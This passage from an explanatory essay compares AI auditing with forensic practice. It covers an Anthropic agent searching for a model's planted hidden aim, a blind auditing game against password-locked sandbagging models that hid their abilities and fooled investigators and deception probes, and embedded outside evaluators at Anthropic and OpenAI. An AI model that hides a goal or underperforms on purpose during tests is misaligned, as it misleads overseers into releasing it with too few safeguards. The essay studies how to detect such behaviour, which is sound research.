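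People cannot play such a game twice, so Anthropic built an AI agent to investigate the same model. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it found the hidden aim in only 13% of runs, partly because it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

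Parallel runs resemble blind verification in that an agent pursuing a wrong idea cannot pass it on to the others while they are working. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. A success rate of 42% is therefore about what four independent runs would achieve if the agent combining the findings always recognised the right answer. The shortfall from 75% could mean that the runs tended to make the same mistakes or that the combining agent passed over correct answers. More varied agents would help with the first problem, and a better way to test the competing answers would help with the second.

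In one of Anthropic's transcripts, for example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the target's behaviour. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were both key to winning the game.

Anthropic used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, so the agent may do worse on other models. Anthropic also warns that its agents sometimes fail in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. The improvement from 13% to 42% is good evidence that pooling separate runs of that agent helps, but weaker evidence about how to organise a human team.

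### What did the blind team conclude in the sandbagging game?

The game that Marks and colleagues ran included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often a team would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include them. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

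A red team of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to sandbag, doing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the five odd habits to confuse investigators. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% confident about each harmless model, and give understandable evidence for its accusations.

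In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, or about 32 per model. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling every model harmless would have been correct for three. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability of every sandbagger, which helped the team identify the one it had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly, the same number it would have got right by accusing them all.

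The blue team failed even though it had different kinds of evidence. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, while other evidence suggested a different conclusion. But the probes also reacted to the red team's distractions, and the blue team found the probe results hard to interpret and validate. A second kind of evidence helps only if investigators know roughly how often it is wrong, because otherwise they cannot decide which source to believe when the two conflict.

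This test was unusually hard because the models had been built to fool the investigators. Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging developers did not intend might be easier to detect, although a model that adapted its strategy could be harder to catch. With only ten models across the practice and final games and a single blue team, they do not try to estimate a detection rate. The game shows that skilled people who knew to expect deception could still be wrong about most of the models they examined.

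After the game, the two teams worked together to try other methods, including sparse autoencoders and new probes, and some showed promise. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won with these methods, because the researchers now knew which models were sandbagging. Unlike a blind investigator, someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it points to the right model.

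The same caution should apply to many demonstrations of interpretability tools. When researchers show that a tool reveals a secret they planted themselves, they show that the information can be found, but not that anyone would have found it without already knowing it. A blind game is the natural way to test that.

### Does it matter who employs the examiner?

Many crime laboratories belong to the police, and some belong to the prosecutor's office. Dror argues for separating the laboratories from both, so that investigators' theories don't reach the examiners and nobody can press an examiner to reconsider an unwelcome result. Experts also tend to favour the side that hired them. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they assess their own models, and in late 2026 two developers began to bring in outsiders.

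Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The update also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require some redactions.

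Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions, but outside readers cannot check much of the reasoning, as if a forensic examiner had given them a conclusion without most of the notes.

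A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team's access is limited, but it has the right to explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

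These arrangements give outsiders some control over what they publish, which is one aim of separating crime laboratories. They do much less to shield the evaluators from the company's theories, because the evaluators work in its offices and talk to its staff. But complete separation would have a serious drawback, because an evaluator who stays outside the company may have little or no access to the model's internals. In the game run by Marks and colleagues, the team without that access was the one that failed.

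Reviewers who already know a company's conclusion can still find gaps in the argument for it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had read a private version of Anthropic's report and other confidential data, so the review was not blind. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An independent reading of the evidence would require the company to give reviewers its raw readouts before its own interpretation of them.
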